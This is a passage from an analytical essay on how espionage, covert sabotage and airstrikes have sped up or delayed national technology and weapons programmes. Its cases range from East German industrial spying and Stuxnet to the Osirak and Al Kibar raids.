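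A small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit. The Stasi began grading information in 1980 and gave only 2.8 per cent of the graded items its top mark. Espionage also helped most in industries already close to West German standards, as one would expect if using stolen knowledge requires local skill. Electronics was a partial exception. It was far behind and received most of the stolen material, which kept it from falling even further behind but did not bring it close to the West. The 2017 version estimates that the industry's productivity gap would have been 562 per cent without espionage, instead of 416 per cent.

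East German industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents, which the economists take as a sign that espionage displaced domestic research. Patents are an imperfect measure, because an engineer who copies a foreign product has nothing new to register. Still, managers who could get stolen information had less reason to pay for research that might fail. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as concluding that espionage is "not a strategy to become a world leader."

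East Germany's attempt to make a 1-megabit memory chip shows the limits of relying on stolen technology. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, a state-owned optics company, submitted a request for documents and samples. Stasi sources delivered manufacturing information in May 1988, a memory chip that June and further technology in September. Filling the request took between 18 and 21 months, in an industry where each generation of chips lasted only a few years. The historian Kristie Macrakis argues that industrial espionage, which had helped the country copy IBM's 360 computer, reached its limits with advanced chips.

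### Why Pakistan could copy centrifuges

Pakistan gained much more from a smaller theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, leaving the gas in the middle richer in uranium-235. Khan took centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that supplied the parts back to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought components, special metals and machine tools in Europe, often through front companies and sometimes before export controls covered the items.

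Pakistan's engineers still needed years to make the centrifuges run reliably, but by the mid-1980s, about ten years after Khan's return, the country could enrich uranium to weapons grade. The European programmes had relied on well over a decade of research in countries with much stronger industries. Nobody can say exactly how much time Khan saved, but without his designs and supplier lists, Pakistan would almost certainly have taken many years longer.

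Centrifuges suited this approach. An enrichment plant uses thousands of identical machines, so engineers who have made one model work can expand by building more of them. If a centrifuge breaks, the others can keep enriching uranium while somebody replaces it. Khan's supplier lists also made parts much easier to obtain, because European companies were willing to sell them.

### Whether modern weapons are too complex to copy

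In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons are much harder to imitate than earlier ones. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to HMS Dreadnought, the British ship that had made older battleships obsolete, but China has struggled to match American fighter aircraft. The Gillis attribute the change to an exponential rise in complexity. A modern fighter combines engines, sensors, special materials and software that all affect one another, and a fault in one can make the others useless. They conclude that imitation no longer saves time or money, and in The Washington Post they told policymakers not to worry so much about Chinese theft.

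Jet engines and aerospace software are good examples of technology that is hard to copy. According to an article in The Diplomat, China had trouble with both, even on fighters a generation older than the American F-35. An engine blade can have the right shape and still fail because the metal cooled at the wrong rate. So the copier also has to master the manufacturing process, which is much harder to steal than the shape.

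Theft may have saved China time even though China has failed to match the best American aircraft. A country can save years through theft and still be behind. Soviet officials thought the F-18 radar documents had saved them five years by letting them imitate a complex modern system, but those officials had an interest in the result.

The copying country's industry also improves. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributed China's better weapons mainly to stronger manufacturing combined with foreign technology obtained through both trade and espionage. According to the testimony, manufacturing was no longer an obstacle, but China still lacked the applied research to build modern weapons on its own, except in a few fields such as missiles. If this is right, a stolen design that China could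 not use in one decade might become useful in the next, unless it was obsolete by then.

Robert Farley adds in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that governments maintain treaties against the spread of weapons because technical barriers alone are too low. Export controls and patent law also slow imitation, so some of the difficulty that Gilli and Gilli attribute to complexity may come from law and policy. Farley also thinks they neglect the arms trade, through which a state can buy an advanced weapon and study it.

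Gilli and Gilli are probably right that theft alone cannot produce a modern fighter engine. Their broader claim, that imitation saves no time or money, is much harder to defend. A rival may also gain enough from a cheaper, less capable copy, particularly if it can build many.

### China's lithography machine

China's attempt to build advanced chipmaking equipment is a current test of this argument. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuits on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML has commercialised it. Its EUV machines sell for about $250 million each, and the company says it has never sold one to a customer in China.

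Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype earlier that year. The prototype generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The account relies mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) repeated it without independent confirmation.

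The project has many features of a consolidated programme. It is part of a national chip strategy under Ding Xuexiang, a close associate of President Xi Jinping, and the technology company Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. For security, recruits work under false names, and Huawei restricts what its teams can share with one another.

The project got its tacit knowledge by hiring former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired. Reuters' sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. China's wider drive to recruit chip specialists offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit, Lin Nan, had led ASML's work on light sources, and his team in Shanghai filed eight patents for them in 18 months. Carter's rule therefore has a large exception, because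 a rival can hire people who have the knowledge it cannot steal.

The project also relies on reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how to make it. About 100 recent graduates dismantle and reassemble components from EUV machines and from an older type of lithography machine. Cameras film each desk, and workers who put a component back together earn a bonus. The parts come from old ASML machines and second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. Taking apart a purchased machine is often legal, but hiding the buyer to obtain restricted parts may break export controls.

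The evidence of theft is weaker. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer whom it accused of stealing trade secrets, but Reuters does not link him to the Shenzhen prototype. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China was using espionage to obtain Western technology. Former employees who shared confidential information would have broken their contracts, and perhaps the law, but Reuters could not determine whether anyone had taken legal action against those in the project. A China watcher quoted by Semafor called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. The authorities may not have been able to prevent all of it, since ASML cannot decide where former employees work and European privacy law limits its ability to track them.

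The Chinese government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and did not produce commercial chips until 2019. If the Chinese team meets the later date, it will have gone from prototype to chips in about five years, compared with ASML's 18. This comparison overstates China's speed, because making a working chip with a prototype is much easier than making a reliable commercial product. But saving a few years would still matter, and the team has the advantage of knowing that the technology works.

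As of December 2025, the main technical obstacle was optics. The machine focuses its light with mirrors that take months to make, and ASML buys its optical systems from the German company Carl Zeiss. Former ASML engineers can explain what the mirrors must do, but many may never have learned to make them.

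## Covert sabotage and the delays it caused

The scarce parts and skills that make a technology hard to copy also make it vulnerable to sabotage. Saboteurs have attacked materials, machines, software and people, usually hoping to delay a programme until a war ended or diplomacy succeeded. The best-documented delays lasted months. Claims of delays lasting years tend to come from officials on the saboteurs' side, and outsiders can rarely check them.

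### What makes a delay last

The most damaging target for a saboteur is an input with no spare stock, no other supplier and no different technical route to the same result. For example, if a plant needs a pump that takes six months to replace, and has enough spares to run for two months, destroying the pump stops the plant for four months. A second supplier that can deliver in three months would cut the stoppage to one month.

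Sabotage also does more damage if nobody detects it, because engineers who do not suspect an attack may install a new pump that fails in the same way. The saboteur can then repeat the operation, and each later attack causes a longer delay because the first one used up the spares. Three attacks on this plant would stop it for 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 months. Once the engineers find the cause, they can usually prevent a fourth attack.

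Few operations have had all three advantages, because governments guard the inputs they cannot replace, and damage large enough to matter usually leads to an investigation.

### Norwegian heavy water, 1943–1944

German physicists in the Second World War wanted to build a reactor that used heavy water, in which deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, replaces ordinary hydrogen. Heavy water slows the neutrons released by fission, making them more likely to split uranium, and absorbs very few of them. The Americans used pure graphite for the same purpose, but the Germans had rejected graphite after testing samples that probably contained impurities. They therefore depended on a single factory at Vemork in occupied Norway, the only large source of heavy water in Europe.

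The first British attempt to destroy the heavy water plant failed in November 1942, when two gliders carrying British engineers crashed in Norway. The Germans executed the survivors, worked out what the target was and strengthened its guard. On the night of 27 February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got into the plant anyway. They blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water, destroyed about half a ton of it and escaped without anyone being killed. The plant was producing again within a few months.

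That November American bombers attacked Vemork. The raid did little damage to the heavy-water cells and killed about 20 Norwegian civilians, but it persuaded the Germans to give up production there and move the remaining stock to Germany. On 20 February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the stock across Lake Tinn, killing 18 people, 14 of them Norwegians. The cargo, much of it only partly concentrated, would have yielded roughly another half-ton of pure heavy water.

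These operations targeted heavy water, which had almost no substitute, but none of them could pass for an accident for long. The Allies had to find a new method each time because the Germans kept improving their defences. Together the attacks restricted the supply. A working reactor would have needed about five tons of heavy water, and Germany never had much more than half of that. Kurt Diebner, one of the project's leading physicists, said after the war that the loss of Norwegian heavy water was the main reason Germany never got a reactor running.

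Heavy water was on the critical path to a German reactor, but the project also lacked nearly everything else it needed for a bomb. Historians such as Mark Walker therefore doubt that the operations determined the project's outcome. In 1942, before any of the attacks, the German army concluded that nuclear weapons would not arrive in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. The project stayed small, and Germany never built the factories that a plutonium bomb would have required. If the Germans had started a reactor in June 1943 and taken the same 31 months as the Americans to get from there to a bomb test, they would have tested a bomb in January 1946, eight months after they surrendered.

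### The Farewell affair

Forty years later the United States tried to sabotage Soviet technology through the Soviet Union's own spies. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence codenamed Farewell, gave France about 4,000 documents on the theft of Western technology. He was an engineer who evaluated the material KGB collectors brought back. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) recounts that Vetrov already had a contact named Prévost, who worked with French counterintelligence and had once helped him hide an incident in Paris from Soviet officials.

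The documents named more than 200 KGB officers working abroad and listed the technology that Moscow still wanted. In January 1982 Gus Weiss, a US National Security Council official, suggested to William Casey, the CIA director, that the United States supply some of these items, altered so that they would look genuine on arrival but fail later. In *Duping the Soviets*, Weiss also describes a cruder operation from the 1970s, when American officials intercepted an embargoed computer on its way to the Soviet Union and filled the container with sandbags. Such a swap deprives the buyer of one computer and is discovered at once, whereas a faulty chip could waste months of an engineer's time before anyone suspected it.

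Sabotage usually stops working once the victim detects it. Weiss thought this plan would work even if the Soviets found out, because they would then distrust everything their collectors obtained. If 5 in every 100 stolen items were faulty and nobody could tell which, the engineers would have to either test all 100 or give up 95 good ones.

According to Weiss, altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went onto a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He does not name the plants or say how much production they lost. He was also describing the success of his own idea. He says the Soviet space shuttle followed a design NASA had rejected, but that shuttle made a successful uncrewed flight in 1988.

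The evidence is better for the documents' effect on Soviet espionage. The CIA shared them with NATO governments, which expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss says the KGB's technology collection in Europe collapsed. The expulsions must also have made the sabotage harder to repeat, because fewer officers remained to steal doctored chips. Vetrov could not update his list either. At about the time Weiss met Casey, Vetrov stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park, and the investigation uncovered his spying. Weiss dates Vetrov's execution to 1983.

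### The pipeline explosion of 1982

The best-known story about this operation, that it blew up a gas pipeline in Siberia, rests on very weak evidence. It comes from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, who had served on the National Security Council. Reed wrote that American intelligence tampered with control software, which the KGB then stole from a Canadian supplier. The software supposedly raised the pressure until the pipe burst, causing "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space." The columnist William Safire told much the same story as a triumph for the CIA. *Farewell Dossier Wrong in a Big Way*, published in The Moscow Times, disputed his account.

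No document has confirmed Reed's account. The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) retells it but acknowledges that the archive had found no primary data or US government records about the explosion. The date is also uncertain, since the archive puts the explosion around the end of October and a newspaper summary of Reed's book puts it in the summer. Weiss proposed the scheme, and his article about it in the CIA's journal mentions the flawed turbines but no explosion.

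Vasily Pchelintsev, who in 1982 ran the KGB office in the region where the blast would probably have happened, called the story "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He knew of only one gas explosion there that year, in April, about 50 kilometres from Tobolsk. By his account, builders had laid a pipe through a marsh without weighting it down or adding a bend to absorb changes in temperature. The pipe rose to the surface on a warm day, then shrank and snapped in the cold that night. The fire spread to a second pipe 12 metres away, but nobody was hurt.

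The explosion Reed described probably never happened. A KGB veteran had reasons to deny an American success, but his account gives a place and a cause. According to a review in Inside Story of Thomas Rid's book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention the attack. Technical experts also doubted that anyone could have hidden such a trap in the simple software of 1982.

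The April accident shows that a broken pipeline may matter little. Pchelintsev said that Chelyabinsk went without gas for one day, the time workers needed to rebuild the damaged sections. Steel pipe is easy to replace in a country that is already building many pipelines.

### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, was a far better documented attempt to make machines fail. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel created it to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. It changed the centrifuges' speed and hid the changes from the plant's operators.

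Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, concluded at the end of 2010 that the attackers wanted to delay enrichment through slow, cumulative damage, which would have helped them to stay hidden. As a hypothetical example, software that breaks 10 centrifuges a month and has a 2 per cent chance of discovery each month would last 50 months on average and break 500 machines. Software that breaks 100 a month and has a 30 per cent chance of discovery would last just over three months and break about 330. But slow damage is also easier to absorb. Iran's centrifuges broke often anyway, at a rate of up to 10 per cent a year according to officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). At Natanz that could mean about 870 machines a year, so the staff were used to replacing them.

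The attackers seem to have become less patient. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* compares a complex early version of the software with a simpler later one and argues that the makers took less care to hide the later version. He speculates that they had become more interested in testing a new kind of weapon than in delaying Iran. Taking less care to hide the software would help to explain why outsiders eventually found it.

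The estimate of about 1,000 lost centrifuges comes from IAEA inspection reports. As Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, explain, Iran removed and replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. The trouble was concentrated in one of the plant's three sections, known as A26, which had 18 groups of 164 centrifuges:

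| Inspection report | Groups in A26 enriching uranium | Groups not enriching |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 |
| February 2010 | 6 | 12, of which Iran had disconnected 11 |

Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation for the centrifuge failures but could not prove it. They found no confirmation that the plant used the equipment the software targeted. Poor manufacturing might also have caused large numbers of centrifuges to fail, though it would not explain why they had worked well at first. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". The head of the country's nuclear agency said staff had stopped it before it did any harm.

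The same IAEA reports provide the main evidence against a long delay. Between November 2009 and February 2010, when the damage was at its worst, Natanz produced enriched uranium faster than before, and it kept up the higher rate for months. According to Cato Institute figures, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

The plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed at its peak, so 1,000 broken machines would be about 11.5 per cent of the total. If all 1,000 had been enriching uranium and Iran had needed a full year to replace them, the plant would have lost roughly 11.5 per cent of a year's production, or six weeks. Counting all 1,804 machines in the 11 disconnected groups raises the estimated loss to about eleven weeks.

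A two-year delay is much harder to reconcile with the stockpile. It would mean that, without Stuxnet, Iran would have had its 2013 stock in 2011. To do that, it would have had to produce about 2,500 kilograms a year from 2008, instead of the roughly 1,500 it averaged. Temporarily losing a ninth of the centrifuges could not have reduced production that much.

Production might still have grown faster without the Stuxnet attack. Natanz performed far below what its designers intended, and during much of 2010 it needed more uranium gas than before to make each kilogram of enriched uranium. In August 2010 six of the centrifuge groups in A26 were still out of service. That November Iran briefly stopped all enrichment, and *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) raised the possibility that Stuxnet was the reason. But Iran was already running its centrifuges below their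 intended speed in 2008 to reduce breakages, and analysts cannot tell how much of the plant's poor performance sabotage caused.

Experts disagree less about Stuxnet's effect on Iran than their conclusions suggest. Their main disagreement is over how many more centrifuges Iran would have run had it not been attacked. Albright's institute decided in early 2011 that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme and slowed its expansion. But the attack "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of enriched uranium, the institute wrote in a report quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The political scientist Jon Lindsay allowed for "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate". Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considered the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive. She saw no setback in the IAEA data, though she accepted that growth might have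 been faster without the attack.

Some officials claimed much longer delays. When Meir Dagan retired as head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in January 2011, he said Iran could not build a bomb before 2015, only one year later than the 2014 date he had forecast in 2009. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the Obama administration internally estimated the setback at 18 months to two years, but that other experts inside the government doubted this.

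Officials may also have been counting delays from more than Stuxnet. Western governments had spent years blocking Iran's purchases abroad, which Albright and colleagues believed had slowed the centrifuge programme significantly. Foreign intelligence services had reportedly tampered with some of the equipment that did get through. Lindsay later came to see Stuxnet as part of two decades of secret campaigns, according to a summary of his talk at the Hertie School. A campaign that long could plausibly have delayed Iran by years, even if Stuxnet alone delayed it by only weeks or months.

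A delay of months can still be useful if a government uses the time. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, a 2015 opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, argues that Stuxnet delayed enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach that year's nuclear agreement. This is doubtful, because Iran had almost ten times as much enriched uranium when serious negotiations began as it had in 2008. Stuxnet may have contributed more by giving Israel a reason to postpone an air strike, the kind of effect Schram's models predict.

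### The failed attempt against North Korea

In May 2015 Reuters reported that the United States had tried a similar attack on North Korea's nuclear programme at about the same time as Stuxnet. According to its sources, people familiar with American intelligence, Stuxnet's developers built related software designed to activate on computers with Korean-language settings, but never got it into the machines that ran the weapons programme. North Korea allowed very few people to use the internet or communicate with foreigners, which gave the Americans few ways to reach those machines. The US government has not confirmed the story.

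Even if the sabotage had succeeded, it might not have delayed North Korea for long. The country had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009 using plutonium, so it already had another source of bomb material. Outsiders also knew little about its centrifuges. In November 2010 North Korean officials surprised visiting Americans by showing them a hall that the officials said contained 2,000 centrifuges. An attacker who does not know where all the plants are cannot tell whether damaging one will delay the programme.

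Lindsay argued from Stuxnet that turning software into a weapon is so complicated that attack is harder, and defence more practical, than people generally assume. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, analysed Stuxnet's costs and benefits and reached a similar view, finding that the attacker's advantage shrinks when the target is physical equipment rather than an information network. North Korea fits their argument, because even the United States could not reach a target that poor and isolated.

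Later American efforts to disrupt North Korean missile tests are even harder to judge. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the missiles in 2014. Many tests of the Musudan missile then failed, but new missiles often fail without sabotage. North Korea switched to a different engine and tested its first intercontinental missile in July 2017.

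### Attacks on scientists

Skilled people can be the hardest resource to replace, especially in a small programme. In the early 1960s Egypt hired German engineers to build rockets, and Israel tried to frighten them away. A supplier to the project disappeared in Munich in 1962, and a parcel bomb sent to a rocket factory that year killed five Egyptians. Many of the Germans left over the next few years, though the West German government was also offering them jobs at home, which may have influenced them as much as the threats did. Egypt had nobody of equal experience to replace them, and it never obtained a reliable guidance system for its rockets.

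The most systematic data come from the American political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark. Their 2025 article for The Conversation reported nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep nuclear or similar weapons from an adversary. At least four countries targeted people working on nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel were allegedly responsible for the most cases, and Britain and the Soviet Union for others. Since 1950, the most frequent targets have worked for Egypt, Iran and Iraq.

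Jordan and Whitlark conclude that losing experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and could make the government want the weapon more. Their data are better evidence of how often states target scientists than of how well it works. The cases include both the Allied capture of German physicists, whose project was already failing, and the murder of mid-career engineers. Many attributions rest on allegations because the responsible state seldom admits its role. States also tend to target scientists while using sanctions and other sabotage against the same programme, which makes it difficult to tell which measure caused a delay.

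The clearest case of a sustained campaign is the one against Iran. The EurAsian Times' *11 U.S. Nuclear & Aerospace Scientists Dead or Missing* (2026) reports that Israel has killed nearly two dozen Iranian nuclear scientists since 2010 because it believes buildings are easier to replace than people. Jordan and Whitlark count 10 deaths between 2007 and early 2025, and at least 14 more when Israel bombed Iran in June 2025.

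Four of the scientists died between 2010 and 2012, while Iran's uranium stock was growing quickly. By then Iran had been training nuclear specialists for decades, and its centrifuge work had become routine enough for others to continue. Designing a warhead depends on fewer people, so the killings may have hurt that work more, but outsiders know least about that part of the programme. The first few deaths probably matter less in a large programme than in a small one like Egypt's.

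### Distrust, purges and stronger defences

Sabotage can slow a programme through the victim's own precautions. If a government adds a two-day security check to each of 100 tasks that must be done in sequence, the programme finishes 200 days later. The first Vemork raid stopped production for less time than that. If staff can make the checks while other work continues, the finishing date may barely change.

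A government that fears sabotage can also turn on its own experts, even when no foreign saboteur has acted. In 1938 Soviet police arrested Sergei Korolev, later the chief designer of the Soviet space programme, on a false charge of sabotage. The authorities had already shot two leaders of his rocket institute, and he spent part of his sentence in a labour camp that nearly killed him. In October 2010, shortly after Stuxnet was discovered, Iran announced the arrest of several alleged "nuclear spies". It is not publicly known whether any of them had helped the attackers, or whether their absence slowed the nuclear programme.

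Sabotage can also prompt precautions that leave the victim better protected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reports Barzashka's argument that the attack was a net benefit to Iran if it wanted a bomb, because it made the Iranians more careful about protecting their plants and let them "progress quietly" while the rest of the world believed they had suffered a serious setback. She may overstate the benefit, since better protection takes money and staff from other work. But once Iran had discovered a weakness in 2010, its enemies could no longer use it later, when the programme was closer to a weapon.

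Sabotage may also make the victim's leaders more determined. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the most important figure in Iran's past nuclear weapons research. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law requiring uranium enrichment to 20 per cent and threatening to restrict inspections. In April 2021 an explosion damaged the power supply at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later Iran announced it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, much closer to weapons grade. Iran was also seeking leverage in negotiations with Washington and might have taken these steps eventually, but the attacks gave its leaders an occasion to take them sooner.

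Sabotage may also expose the attacker to similar attacks. Stuxnet spread well beyond Iran, and Albright and colleagues warned that hostile countries could modify it for use against American power grids. They also thought governments that felt wronged might feel justified in retaliating in kind. A state whose infrastructure is more vulnerable than its target's has to weigh these risks against a delay that may last only months.

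## Open attacks on facilities and how programmes responded

An air raid can destroy in minutes a plant that took years to build. Unlike with covert sabotage, the government under attack also knows at once that someone is trying to stop its programme. It usually still has its records and most of its scientists, and sometimes its bomb material. How long the raid delays the programme therefore depends on what survived and how the government responds.

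### Peenemünde, August 1943

Germany developed the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Britain learned about the work from agents, captured officers' conversations and aerial photographs. On the night of 17 August 1943 it sent 596 bombers, which dropped about 1,800 tons of bombs. The crews aimed first at the housing estate where the engineers slept, and they killed Walter Thiel, who led work on the rocket's engine. But many early bombs fell about two miles too far south, on a camp for foreign labourers, who made up most of the roughly 730 dead.

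The raid wrecked workshops and offices but left the wind tunnel and the main test stands usable. Walter Dornberger, the general in charge of the rocket programme, put the delay at four to six weeks. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote of six to eight weeks in his diary, and some Allied estimates reached two months.

Before the raid the Germans had planned to assemble V-2s at several factories, including one at Peenemünde. Afterwards they moved production into tunnels under a hill near Nordhausen, in central Germany. The first concentration camp prisoners arrived there before the end of August, and the underground factory delivered its first rockets around the end of the year. About 60,000 prisoners passed through Mittelbau-Dora, the camp that supplied the labour, and roughly a third of them died.

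Germany began firing V-2s at Paris and London in September 1944. The raid probably did not delay this by as much as two months, because the rockets were still breaking up in flight well into 1944. Finishing the factory six weeks earlier would only have produced more faulty rockets. Thiel's death and the interruption to testing are more likely to have mattered, since the engineers needed test flights to find the fault. The Germans also moved many test launches to Poland, where the resistance recovered parts of an unexploded rocket, which a British aircraft flew out in July 1944.

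### Sabotage in France and the raid on Osirak

In the mid-1970s Iraq agreed to buy a research reactor, known as Osirak, from France. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. In a covert attack in April 1979, saboteurs blew up the reactor's core in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, shortly before it was due to be shipped. An unknown environmentalist group claimed responsibility, but most accounts blame Israel. France repaired the damage, and the attack delayed the project by months rather than years. The murder of Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian nuclear scientist working for Iraq, in a Paris hotel in June 1980 did not stop the project either.

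Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor site in September 1980, eight days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s attacked the nearly finished reactor with 16 bombs of about a ton each. They destroyed it and killed ten Iraqis and a French technician. Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. That deadline gave its government a reason not to wait for diplomacy. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

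### Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb

Amos Yadlin, who flew in the 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor and later headed Israeli military intelligence, wrote that after that attack and the 2007 attack on Syria's reactor, the two countries' nuclear programmes "were never fully resumed". This view is defensible. Iraq had no enrichment plant in 1981, so a reactor was its most obvious route to bomb material. France discussed rebuilding Osirak but did not, and Iraq never replaced it. Iraq had no nuclear weapon when an American-led coalition fought it over Kuwait in 1991.

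Yadlin's wording leaves out the 26 years between the two raids, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Several scholars have found that the destruction of Osirak convinced Iraq's leaders that they needed their own deterrent.

It is also unclear how much plutonium Osirak could have supplied. Its fuel contained very little uranium-238, the material from which a reactor makes plutonium. Iraq would have had to place extra uranium around the core, where French technicians and international inspectors might well have noticed it. If they had, France would probably have stopped supplying fuel, and the reactor would have shut down. So even if Israel had not destroyed the reactor, Iraq might not have been able to use it to make plutonium for long.

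In the most influential reassessment, *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". Before 1981 Iraqi leaders were interested in nuclear weapons but had not given their scientists a firm order, enough money or an organisation suited to the task. After the raid Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, from detention, and Jafar took charge of a secret effort to enrich uranium. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre where Osirak had stood. By 1987 Iraq was also working on the weapon itself.

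The new route was slower. Iraq relied heavily on electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. The Manhattan Project had used this method, but most countries had dropped it because it needs a lot of electricity and labour. It suited Iraq because its engineers could make much of the equipment themselves and so attract less attention abroad. Braut-Hegghammer calls the programme grossly inefficient but judges that it had reached the threshold of a weapons capability by 1991.

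That judgement needs some qualification, because Iraq's enrichment machines had produced only a tiny amount of material, none of it good enough for a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq tried to build a single weapon quickly from the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors. Some of this fuel, which France had supplied for Osirak, had survived the raid. Coalition bombing in 1991 interrupted the attempt, and inspectors later removed the fuel.

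The raid may not have caused all of the expansion. The historians Hal Brands and David Palkki found captured Iraqi records in which Saddam talked before 1981 about the advantages an Arab bomb would give in a war with Israel. He was also fighting Iran, a much larger country, for most of the 1980s. He might therefore have ordered a serious weapons programme without the raid, perhaps using what his scientists had learned from Osirak.

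An invented example shows how the raid could have delayed an Iraqi bomb and also made one more likely. Suppose that without the raid Iraq had a 30 per cent chance of ever building a bomb, and would have finished it by 1989 if it did. Suppose the raid raised that chance to 90 per cent but moved the finishing date to 1993. In 1990 the raid would have made Israel safer, by cutting the risk that Iraq had a bomb from 30 per cent to zero. By 1994 it would have tripled that risk. The American political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

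Israel never had to face the later risk because Saddam invaded Kuwait, and the war and inspections that followed ended his nuclear programme. Bombing alone would probably not have ended it, because American planners began the war with only two nuclear targets and inspectors later found about 20 sites. The 1981 raid probably delayed an Iraqi plutonium bomb, but the evidence that it delayed an Iraqi bomb of any kind is much weaker.

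### Al Kibar, September 2007

Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, was much better suited to making plutonium. It resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and American officials believed North Koreans had helped build it. Syria had kept it secret from IAEA inspectors, and the site had no power lines to suggest that it would generate electricity. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007, shortly before it was ready to start.

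Syria cleared away the wreckage, put up another building and denied that the site had ever held a reactor. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate, since he did not have to explain to the public why he had not responded. IAEA inspectors visited in 2008 and found traces of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

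Analysts cannot give a firm figure for the delay because there is no public evidence that Syria tried to build another reactor. Construction at Al Kibar had taken about six years, so at the same pace a replacement would have been ready around 2013. By then Syria was in a civil war. The programme depended on foreign help and a single site, and Syria had few specialists who could have started again without North Korea.

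One argument against such raids is that the problem may go away without them. *The Begin Doctrine*, a paper from the Israeli research institute INSS, examines the policy of preventing hostile states from acquiring nuclear weapons, which is named after prime minister Menachem Begin. It acknowledges that a hostile regime might change in time, or that the major powers might stop the programme, as they did in Libya. In Syria, however, waiting would have been dangerous, because the Islamic State group seized the area around Al Kibar in 2014 and would have found a reactor there.

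### Iran, June 2025

Iran was much closer to a bomb than Iraq or Syria had been. By June 2025 it had a large stock of enriched uranium, thousands of centrifuges and decades of experience. The IAEA had found no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme, but Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to build one. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and on 22 June the United States attacked the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The campaign destroyed the only above-ground enrichment plant, at Natanz, according to The Straits Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. It badly damaged or destroyed the underground plants at Natanz and at Fordow, which lies inside a mountain.

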